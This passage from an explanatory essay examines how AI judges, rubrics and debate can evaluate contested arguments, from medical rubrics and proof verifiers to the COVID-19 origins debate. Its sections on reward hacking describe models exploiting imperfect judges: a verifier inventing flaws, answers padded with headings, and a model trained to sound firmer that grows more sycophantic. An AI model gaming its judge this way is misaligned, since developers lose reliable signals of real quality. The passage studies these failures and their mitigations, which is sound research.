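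Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key, the formula gives the same 1 or 0 as RLVR.

One medical rubric covers a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The answer must use the right formula and recommend a specific, cautious dose, and it should explain why correcting the problem too fast is risky. A rubric for an essay against closing the street might look like this:

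| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives evidence from similar towns | 1.0 | Yes |
| Answers the point that trade later recovers | 0.7 | No |
| Discusses deliveries | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids claims that go beyond the evidence | 0.9 | Yes |

This essay scores 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. The weights are those Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to pitfalls. But they got slightly better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score.

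In most of the experiments, a language model wrote the rubrics, usually with a reference answer to work from. The reference answers were important. These are scores on HealthBench, a test that uses doctors' rubrics to grade answers about health, after different kinds of training:

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| A mark out of ten | 23.9% | 31.7% |
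| A mark guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Training with either a rubric or a reference answer added about 8 points on HealthBench, and training with both added 12. The gain from rubrics alone is encouraging because contested questions have no reference answer that both sides accept. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A smaller gain on a multiple-choice science test is better evidence that the answers improved.

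### Using a reasoning model as the judge

A conventional reward model gives each answer a numerical score without writing out any reasons. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) replace it with a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning about each answer before scoring it. They call the method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model.

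In RLLM, developers first collect answers from the model they want to improve, have a strong model label each one right or wrong, and use RLVR to train a judge to reproduce the labels. They then use the judge's scores to train the original model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 35.2% to 43.4% on five mathematics competitions, although the judge had no reference answers. When trained with the best of three conventional reward models, it reached only 36.1%.

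The judge had to be stronger than the model it was judging. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge for a model of the same size did not help. Training the large judge helped only when it used answers from the model the judge would later score. Training it on other models' answers gave slightly worse results than not training it.

For open-ended requests, Aggarwal and colleagues had the small model compare pairs of its own answers, without training it specifically to judge. This worked about as well as the better of two conventional reward models on one general test, and somewhat better on difficult requests. Other language models graded these tests, so the results reflect those models' preferences. Aggarwal and colleagues left training a judge for such requests to future work. That would be harder than in mathematics, because the judge needs labels to learn from and these are harder to get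 for open-ended requests.

Training with a fairly accurate grader can still make a model worse. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on problems whose answers were complicated mathematical expressions. One grader agreed with people on 83% of a set of difficult cases, and training with it lowered the model's average score from 13.3% to 9.5%. Training with a grader that agreed 95% of the time raised the score to 31.8%. LLM judges agree with people about arguments much less than 83% of the time, partly because people also disagree with one another.

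### Training one model to find flaws and another to check them

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. Ten months after R1's release, however, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) described how DeepSeek had trained a model to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean cannot check.

Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was

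> 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier predicted 0, the reward was 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that misses the skipped case, reports a nonexistent error elsewhere and predicts 0.5 still earns the full reward. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms, and used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score based entirely on a nonexistent flaw could earn nothing.

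The meta-verifier's average mark for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before. The 0.96 is a little less impressive than it looks because the verifier had been trained to get high marks from the meta-verifier.

DeepSeek next trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. The model also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of the reward depended on how accurate that assessment was. The model therefore got a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for claiming that a bad proof was correct. As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and kept the flaws that most runs of the meta-verifier confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human labels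 entirely.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's grades.

Much of this method depends on the properties of mathematical proofs. Experts can usually agree on whether a proof has a fatal gap, which gives the verifier reliable labels. One such gap is enough to reject the proof, so a single confirmed flaw can determine the score. A proof can also be complete, so if 64 attempts to find a flaw all fail, the proof is probably sound. The same number of attempts would turn up an objection to any essay about a shopping street, because there is always another consideration to raise, but the objection could be correct without defeating the conclusion.

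Checking whether a reported flaw is real should carry over better, at least when the answer can be found in the text. For example, RoastMyPost flagged a generalisation as unsupported even though most of the post supported it. A second model that read the whole post could have rejected that flag without deciding whether the post's conclusion was right.

### A tournament of moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers, and then measured whether its moral judgement had improved. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, used a small version of Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters.

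The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. In one typical dilemma, a man can feed a starving child only by stealing bread. A logic program checked a formal version of each dilemma to confirm that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. This prevented the model from proposing an easy compromise. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism, for a total of 780 prompts.

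For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments. The same model then judged all 28 pairs in both orders, making 56 judgements. It was instructed to consider the 15 dimensions of argument quality from Wachsmuth's scheme and choose an overall winner. If the winner changed when the order was reversed, the pair counted as a tie.

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so the researchers used a version that does:

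> P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + v × e^(s_j))

As before, s_i and s_j are the strengths of the two arguments. The extra number v is greater than 1 and controls how common ties are. Suppose the strengths are 1 and 0 and v is 1.5. The stronger argument wins with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.5) = 0.64. The weaker wins with probability 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 2.718) = 0.20, and the remaining 0.16 is the chance of a tie. Two equally strong arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time.

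An argument's reward was its estimated strength, minus a penalty if it was longer than the others in its group. Training then compared each reward with the average reward of the other seven arguments, much as in R1's training. The updates applied only to the visible argument, not to the reasoning trace before it.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also compared the judge's choices with crowdworkers' ratings of 15,000 pairs of short arguments. The judge chose the same argument regardless of their order in about two thirds of the pairs, and it agreed with the crowdworkers on 78.5% of those. Agreement was 93% where the crowdworkers had a strong preference but only 55%, close to chance, where their ratings were similar. A larger, 31-billion-parameter Gemma model agreed with the crowdworkers only slightly more often, at 80.4%, but it chose consistently in 89% of the pairs.

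By these measures the judge was reasonably good but not excellent. However, people had written all of these arguments, and nobody checked whether the judge was equally good at comparing arguments written by the model.

### Firmer verdicts without better judgement

The researchers tested the model before and after training on dilemmas, requests for advice and fables that it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before | After |
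|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Moral sycophancy means siding with whoever tells the story. The test for it describes a conflict from each person's point of view, and a sycophantic model says both narrators are in the right. Accepting the user's framing means answering a question without challenging a doubtful assumption in it. In the fable test, the model must choose the fable's moral from five options.

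The trained model gave clearer advice and was much less affected by the order of the options. But it was about as likely as before to side with the narrator, accepted users' assumptions more often, and understood fables slightly less well. A tester who checked only for consistency would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

The level of framing acceptance is very uncertain because the model graded its own answers. When the larger Gemma model graded them, the figure rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two sets of grades differ on how common the problem is, but both show that it got worse.

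The model's style also changed between its first and second pass through the dilemmas. Its use of "must" and "should" rose by 24% to 49%, depending on the ethical standpoint, and it used "because", "though" and "even if" less. In an argument about state execution, the first version gave a reason why a person has unconditional worth, "because it is a rational agent", while the later one mostly just sounded firm, with the line "we must move beyond sentimentality".

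The judge had rewarded this change. Of all the style features the researchers measured, "must" and "should" had the strongest association with winning. The model also used "can" and "may" more, so its arguments did not simply become more dogmatic. They grew from about 780 to 1,078 words despite the penalty for length. The penalty compared each argument only with the others in its group of eight, so it had no effect when all eight grew together.

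De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a firmer model accepts more of what users tell it because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the most readily available premise, usually the one in the prompt. An experiment without training fits this explanation. Showing the original model four well-chosen examples cut presentation flips to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Moral sycophancy fell to 26.8% in the same experiment, so it does not always rise with acceptance of the user's framing.

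Two more training runs, one with machine-written dilemmas and one that also updated the reasoning trace, produced the same gain in consistency and slightly more sycophancy. But all three runs used the same small model, which served as its own judge. A larger model might learn something more useful from the same tournament, and an outside judge might reward different behavior.

The experiment is also incomplete evidence against the method, because nobody has had people rate the trained model's arguments to check whether they improved. If they did, the results suggest that arguing well does little for moral judgement. But the arguments may only have come to sound better, in which case the judge gave high scores to arguments that were no better, and rewarding good arguments has not yet been tested fairly.

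### How training exploits a judge's weaknesses

A judge can pass on only the standards it has. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the difficulty as a sum:

> judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose that one essay has a quality of 7 and another a quality of 6, but the judge unintentionally gives the second 2 extra points for its confident tone. The second essay wins by 8 to 7, and training makes the confident tone more common. Because this bias helps the same kind of essay every time, it does more harm than noise, which helps each essay about equally often and averages out over many comparisons.

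Researchers call the result over-optimisation. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that when a model trains against an imperfect reward model, the real quality of its answers rises at first and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in training. Every 20 steps, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much, grade answers to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. By the end of training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and lists with little content.

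Claude Sonnet 4.6 has its own biases, but a fixed bias would only shift its scores up or down. It could not make them fall while the other judge's scores rose.

A stronger judge doesn't remove the problem if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

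The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but very hard to list all the ways it could mislead. A rubric for an essay about the street might likewise give credit for evidence from similar towns, and unless the judge checks that evidence, an invented town would get as much credit as a real one.

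### Better rubrics, independent judges and checked criticisms

The evidence that adding more penalties improves a rubric is weak. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria, which penalize mistakes, from their rubrics, the trained model did just as well. They suspect that the language model writing the rubrics could not predict which mistakes would matter.

Yang and colleagues tried making the rubric less predictable. Their method ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion does not always raise the reward. On science questions, the score that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an 8-billion-parameter model still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins, and a developer could combine the two methods.

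Developers can also mix in questions with known answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which training on both answer keys and rubrics did better than training on either alone. Developers can instead reward a narrower skill than arguing well. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to make the tone of arguments more appropriate, using separate classifiers to grade each edit and the finished text. Appropriate tone is easier to define than argument quality, but a civil argument can still be bad.

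The evidence for stronger and more independent judges is better. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often three other models all rejected credit that the training judge had just begun to give the model on a criterion. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejection rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge also reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half. But both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

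Developers can at least use a judge that takes no part in training to decide when to stop. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, stopping near step 240 would have avoided the decline. But on contested questions, a second judge may have the same preferences as the first. The larger Gemma model was far more consistent than the small one but agreed with people only slightly more often, so it might also have rewarded "must" and "should". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not train a model against it, which would be the natural next experiment.

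Checking the criticisms themselves has worked well for proofs, as DeepSeek's contest results show, but none of these experiments tried it on moral or political arguments. It might help with the weakness that the tournament made worse. A critic could look for assumptions that an argument takes from the user without support, and a second model could confirm that each assumption is present and that the verdict depends on it. People would have to label the first examples, as the mathematicians did for DeepSeek. They could probably agree more easily on whether an argument relies on an assumption than on whether the assumption is reasonable.

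## Disputed questions of fact

The origin of COVID-19 has a right answer, but nobody has established it. The two main explanations are that the virus passed to people from animals, probably at a market in Wuhan, China, and that it leaked from a laboratory there. Much of the work on questions like this consists of reading documents and checking calculations, which seems well suited to AI. But careful people have reached very different conclusions from the same evidence, and there is no answer key to show which of them reasoned well.

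### A debate for $100,000

Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer open questions by putting a number on every piece of evidence. He offers to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions, one of which is that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, took the bet. The two sides argued for about 15 hours over three sessions. The judges, whom both sides had agreed on, were Will van Treuren, who has a background in microbiology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) summarises the debate.

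Miller's main evidence came from the market. The first officially confirmed patient sold goods there, and about half of the first 40 known patients had some link to it. Traces of the virus clustered in the corner where stalls sold wild animals, including raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses.

Wilf's side pointed to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's main centres of coronavirus research. In 2018, the institute and American partners had proposed giving bat coronaviruses a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps a virus infect the airways. The virus that causes COVID-19 has such a site, unlike its closest known relatives. Miller replied that the proposal never received its grant, that the American partners would have done this part of the work, and that an engineer would not have chosen such an odd version of the site.

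Both judges decided for a natural origin. Alexander moved from close to 50-50 to 90-10 in favour of it. Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim raised its probability of a laboratory leak in an updated analysis. The dispute continues. In *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, Weissman (2026) criticizes an influential 2022 study that placed the first human infections at the market.

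### How small differences multiply

Six people quantified the evidence: Wilf, Miller, the two judges, Alexander, and Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. Their results span 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because Miller multiplied about twenty improbabilities together to get an extremely small chance of a leak. Alexander first described this as partly a joke at Rootclaim's expense, but in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* he accepts that Miller was entirely joking. Without Miller's result, the range is about 7 orders of magnitude. The four people who did not debate differed by a factor of 50.

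All six used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each item:

> final odds = starting odds × r_1 × r_2 × ... × r_n

Each r is the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 3 means the item is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the rival.

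Suppose two analysts agree that a hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and that ten pieces of evidence all favour it. One gives each piece a ratio of 3 and the other gives each a ratio of 1.5:

| | Ratios of 3 | Ratios of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ratios multiplied | 59,049 | 57.7 |
| Final odds | 59 to 1 in favour | 17 to 1 against |
| Probability | 98% | 5% |

One analyst is nearly certain that the hypothesis is true, and the other thinks it very unlikely. Their results differ 1,024-fold because one used a ratio of 3 at each of ten steps where the other used 1.5, and 2^10 = 1,024. Yet no single step looks absurd, since few people could explain why the location of a cluster of patients is three times as likely under one theory rather than 1.5 times.

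The same arithmetic makes the real spread less surprising. Disagreeing by a factor of about 1.5 at each of ten steps can produce a final difference of a factor of 50, while disagreeing by a factor of 14 at each of twenty steps can produce a difference of 23 orders of magnitude. A factor of 50 can still reverse a conclusion, for example by changing odds of 7 to 1 for a hypothesis into odds of 7 to 1 against it. The four neutral analysts avoided such a reversal only because they all clearly leaned the same way.

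Neither judge put much trust in the numbers. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a calculation, and doubted that such a calculation was an appropriate method. Van Treuren thought that Bayesian analysis makes reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective, because people still choose the evidence and the values by intuition.

### Wilf's complaint

Wilf thought he had lost the comparison because of his own caution. He argued that people should rarely give extreme odds, because the argument behind them may contain a mistake. A prosecutor might calculate that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA from a crime scene, but a laboratory error is far more likely. Wilf said he could have put the chance of the furin cleavage site evolving naturally at one in a million, but used one in 20 for this reason. Miller put the chance that a leaked virus would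 first appear at the market at one in 10,000 and did not moderate it.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, calls this restraint steelmanning the other side. He argues that when the judges could not choose between the two sides' figures, they roughly averaged them, which favoured the side with the more extreme numbers.

The effect can be large. If we treat each of these figures as a likelihood ratio and ignore all other evidence, the raw numbers favour a leak by 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 to 1. Moderating only Wilf's number, with no change in the facts, makes them favour a natural origin by 10,000 / 20 = 500 to 1.

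Wilf is right that a fair comparison has to treat both sides' numbers the same way. His complaint is less convincing as an explanation of why he lost, since both judges presented their calculations as secondary to their other reasoning. Alexander also thought Miller's evidence had held up under questioning and Wilf's had not.

Moderating every number can also lead to errors. Alexander imagines someone who lists 100 far-fetched ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and cautiously gives each a 1% chance. The probability of a sunrise is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. How far to moderate a number depends on how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong, and nobody has a good record of that for arguments about the origins of pandemics.

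### What a checker can settle

A checker could have helped with much of this, including the arithmetic. Miller's one in 10,000 was the share of Wuhan's people who sold goods at the market, which is roughly right for about 1,000 vendors in a city of 12 million. He also argued that the virus could not have spread unnoticed for long, because cases doubled every 3.5 days. Four more weeks would mean eight more doublings, and so 2^8 = 256 times as many cases as doctors saw. That calculation is correct, but it assumes that the virus spread as fast before its discovery as afterwards, which Wilf disputed.

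A checker can also find errors of logic. Wilf points out that one in 10,000 is the probability of an outbreak at the market if the virus leaked. To get a likelihood ratio, an analyst must compare it with the probability of an outbreak there if the virus came from animals. Wilf puts the latter below 3%, because earlier spillovers had mostly happened elsewhere. At 3%, the ratio is 0.03 / 0.0001 = 300, not 10,000. Wilf also thinks that a busy, enclosed market had at least a 1% chance of hosting the first visible cluster after a leak, which would reduce the ratio to 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. Any competent checker can confirm that the division is necessary. Most of the disagreement is about the 3% and the 1%, which are judgements about markets.

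Other claims depend on what a document contains. Wilf's side cited 92 possible cases from before the first confirmed one. According to *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, investigators working with the World Health Organization picked out 92 cases compatible with COVID-19 from 76,253 records of illness in Wuhan, then rejected all 92 after a closer review. A checker with their report could correct anyone who cites the 92 as confirmed cases, but it could not conclude that nobody had caught the virus earlier, because the investigators wrote that they could not rule out earlier infections.

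Double counting matters even more when many ratios are multiplied. Suppose the ten items in the worked example are really five facts, each stated twice in different words. The first analyst's total then falls from 59,049 to 3^5 = 243, and the second's from 57.7 to 1.5^5 = 7.6. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, their probabilities become 20% and 0.8%. Both now think the hypothesis is probably false, and the gap between their odds has shrunk from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. The checker can produce this result without deciding whether 3 or 1.5 is the better ratio.

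Partial dependence between pieces of evidence is harder to assess. Alexander gives the example of two oddities in the furin cleavage site. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose the first and a 1 in 20 chance that they would choose the second, multiplying gives a 1 in 200 chance of both. But engineers who were deliberately testing unusual sites might well choose both. If the second oddity has a 1 in 2 chance once the first is present, the combined probability is 1 in 20. A checker can flag that the two may be related and recalculate the result for different degrees of dependence, but judging which degree is realistic requires knowing how such laboratories work.

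A checker could also look for very strong evidence on both sides, which Wilf considers a warning sign. If one item favours a leak by 10,000 to 1 and another favours a natural origin by 10,000 to 1, something extremely unlikely happened whichever theory is true. A mistake in the analysis is usually a better explanation. Such evidence doesn't prove there was a mistake, though, because, as Alexander notes, anyone who examines fifty features of a virus should expect to find a one-in-fifty coincidence.

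### AI debate on claims with accepted answers

Wilf also blamed the format, which rewarded a debater who could recall hundreds of details on the spot. Two copies of the same AI model would at least start with equal knowledge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a debate leads people towards the truth on subjects where they already hold strong views.

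They used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against journal articles. The 68 human judges came from a pool of 650 people, and half held mainstream views about COVID-19 while the other half were sceptical of them. A judge first marked a claim true or false. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the others, a single copy of GPT-4o acted as an adviser and argued for one answer, chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The judge then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these shares of correct answers:

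| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Its advantage over the single adviser was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptical judges it was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the benefit came from judges keeping correct answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% with debate.

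Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing an adviser. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after hearing an adviser.

The comparison depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. In the combined detailed results, judges gave the right answer in about 84% of sessions where the adviser argued for it and about 37% of sessions where it argued for the wrong one. With an adviser that was right 70% of the time, judges would therefore have been right about 70% of the time (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 ≈ 70), roughly the same as with debate. They would have done better with a more reliable adviser. This estimate is rough, because judges might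 respond differently to an adviser with a known record, but it suggests that debate is most valuable when nobody knows how far to trust a single adviser.

Language models also served as judges. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, 70.7%, both close to the human figure. When Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge as a particular participant, with that person's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when they also told the debaters about the role.

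This result is strange because the roles were supposed to imitate people who were right only 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the human judges' verdicts on debates only 66.1% of the time when playing a role and 67.9% when not, so whatever made it more accurate did not bring its verdicts closer to theirs. GPT-4o's training data also included a great deal about COVID-19, and the arguments it judged came from copies of itself. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about the climate too, but only with models as judges.

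Rahman and colleagues could calculate these percentages only because experts had already labelled the claims. Running the same debate about the laboratory and the market would show only which side the judges preferred.

Choosing claims with accepted answers probably also made the debates easier to judge well, because when experts have settled a question, the debater on the right side can cite good evidence. If the best evidence is missing, both debaters have to rely on incomplete evidence, and the more skilful arguer may have a bigger advantage. The 70% figure therefore probably overstates how well debate would perform on an open question, although no experiment of this kind could confirm that.

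### COVID-19, black holes and eggs

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) took the opposite approach, funding better tools without requiring them to produce an answer. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) announced FLF's competition in June 2026, with about $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had to design ways of using AI to investigate difficult questions and demonstrate them on three cases.

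The first question was the origin of COVID-19, with the Rootclaim debate as starting material. The second was whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Scientists consider this question closed, so the task was to show what their confidence rests on and where the argument is weakest. The question is also a useful control, because a tool that made it look as uncertain as the origin of COVID-19 would be exaggerating doubt. The third was whether eggs are healthy, a question so vague that an investigator first has to work out what to ask.

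Sourbut and Jacobson divide an investigation into three layers:

- Ingestion means extracting claims from documents, recording who made them and when, and recognising the same claim in different words.
- Structure means recording which claims support or oppose which others, and which part of the question each one addresses.
- Assessment means deciding what to believe or investigate next. It includes finding the disagreements that matter most, noticing missing evidence, allowing for errors in the analysis itself, and flagging related evidence that someone has treated as independent.

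Most of the problems with the six estimates belong to the third layer, but the first two layers can prevent some of them. For example, a tool that detects when two reports cover the same 92 suspected cases will not count those cases twice.

*Judging Criteria*, the competition's guide for judges, lists seven qualities: how much an entry helps a thoughtful person reason, whether it works on other questions, whether others can build on its output, whether it improves with better models and more computing power, how clearly it explains its method, how well it resists manipulation, and whether it offers new insight. To count as helpful, an entry had to be meaningfully better than a careful investigation with existing AI research tools. Judges were to try the tools themselves on questions they cared about.

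The seven judging criteria don't include whether an entry reaches the right conclusion. That is sensible, since two of the three cases have no agreed conclusion. But the prizes therefore reflect the judges' opinion of what helps people reason, and a tool could impress the judges while leading its users to wrong conclusions.

FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards on 1 October 2026. One winner, Bruce Lewis, received $5,000, the minimum for the lowest of three prize tiers, for additions to a website called HowTruthful. The site shows a single statement with the arguments for and against it, and users rate each from 1 to 5 for truthfulness. Lewis (2026) reports in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* that the judges were divided about the site's very plain design.

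Lewis had rejected any use of AI on the site because he did not want people to hand over their judgement to it. He changed his mind because of the competition's three layers. AI now breaks essays and videos into statements and links them under human supervision, but people still do all the assessment. This division is reasonable because anyone can check an extracted statement against the original video. But the earlier layers can still influence the verdict. If the AI splits one fact into two statements, a user who rates both may count it twice without noticing.

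### Substitutes for ground truth

A developer who wants to test a tool on questions like the origin of COVID-19 has no answer key, and the obvious substitute is expert opinion. Alexander cites a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries, most of whom favoured a natural origin, although he links to criticism of the survey. Experts know things that outsiders miss, as the astrophysics example showed. But they also read the same papers and may have a stake in the answer, as virologists clearly do in whether virology caused a pandemic. Alexander accuses some Western virologists of trying early on to persuade the public that the leak theory was not worth considering. A tool trained to match expert opinion would reproduce any such bias.

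Groups that share sources may also appear to confirm one another. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, put the chance of a natural origin at 75%, but they named the Rootclaim debate as one of the ten sources they found most interesting. A prediction market also moved towards a natural origin as the videos came out, but traders were betting on who would win the debate, and Alexander suspects that some late bets were based on hints from the participants' behaviour. The judges, the forecasters and the market are therefore far from independent evidence.

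A later discovery would be a better standard, and forecasters already rely on questions that events will settle. But for disputes about the past, the discovery may take decades or never come. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* notes that scientists took seven years to find the animal source of the 2009 flu pandemic. According to the same article, the authorities in Wuhan had the market's animals killed without testing any raccoon dogs, so the best evidence may be gone.

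An apparent discovery can also be wrong. Contamination probably explains most of the early reported detections of the virus in wastewater, including one in Brazilian samples from November 2019 that would have changed the timeline. These detections contained mutations that the virus acquired only in late 2020.

Even proof of the answer to one question reveals little about an analyst's method. If proof of a natural origin emerged, someone who had given it 90% and someone who had given it 99.99% would both look right, and the proof would favour the second over the first by a factor of only 1.11 (0.9999 / 0.9). Telling them apart would take many resolved questions. Historical cases could supply some, but a language model has probably read how they ended, and the solved cases may have been easier than the ones still open.

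The remaining option is to test whether people who use the method agree. Alexander suggests that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and show that they reach the same answers to hard questions without comparing notes. This would be impressive, given that estimates had differed by 23 orders of magnitude, but it would show only that the method is consistent, since five people who had learned from Wilf when to make a number less extreme might all repeat his mistakes.

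Repeated runs of one AI model are an extreme version of the same problem, because they share everything the model learned in training. Ten runs that all favour a leak are much like one fact listed ten times as evidence.

Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, but these models still learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's answers, so they may share mistakes, as LLM judges do. Suppose two models each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 64 / 68 = 94% of the time. If instead they are both wrong on 15% of the questions, they are both right on 75%, so when they agree they are right only 75 / 90 = 83% of the time, barely more than the 80% for either model alone.

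A developer should measure this overlap on questions with known answers before treating agreement among models as evidence. The overlap may well be larger on disputed questions, where every model depends on the same few studies. On the origin of COVID-19, for instance, models that all learned from the 2022 study of the market would tend to make the same error if Weissman's criticism of that study is correct.

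## Moral and philosophical questions

People who disagree about the origin of COVID-19 still agree that the question has a right answer, but philosophers disagree about whether moral questions do. Nobody can therefore count on a later discovery to show who judged a moral argument well. But most moral arguments also contain factual claims and inferences, which a checker can evaluate.

### What a checker can test in a moral argument

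Here is a short argument about organ donation:

> Presuming that people consent to organ donation, unless they opt out, would save lives. The law ought to presume consent wherever doing so would save lives. So the law ought to presume that people consent to organ donation.

The first premise is factual, and the second is a value premise, a claim about what ought to happen. The argument is valid, but only with the second premise, because saving lives does not by itself imply anything about what the law ought to do. When someone leaves such a premise out, a checker can supply it and confirm that the conclusion then follows.

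A checker can also test the factual premise, for example by looking at what happened to transplant numbers in countries that changed their law and whether those countries hired more transplant staff at the same time. The evidence may be mixed, but both sides can agree on what would count as evidence.

The value premise has no agreed test. A checker can only compare it with the arguer's other commitments. Suppose the arguer has also written that hospitals must never use patients' records for research without asking, even when the research would save lives. The value premise implies that the law ought to presume consent for records too. The arguer could change their mind about the records, or narrow the premise to people who have died. The checker can show that one of the two views has to change, but not which one. An opponent who thinks nobody may ever use a person's body without explicit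 permission could be consistent, and the checker would then find no conflict to report.

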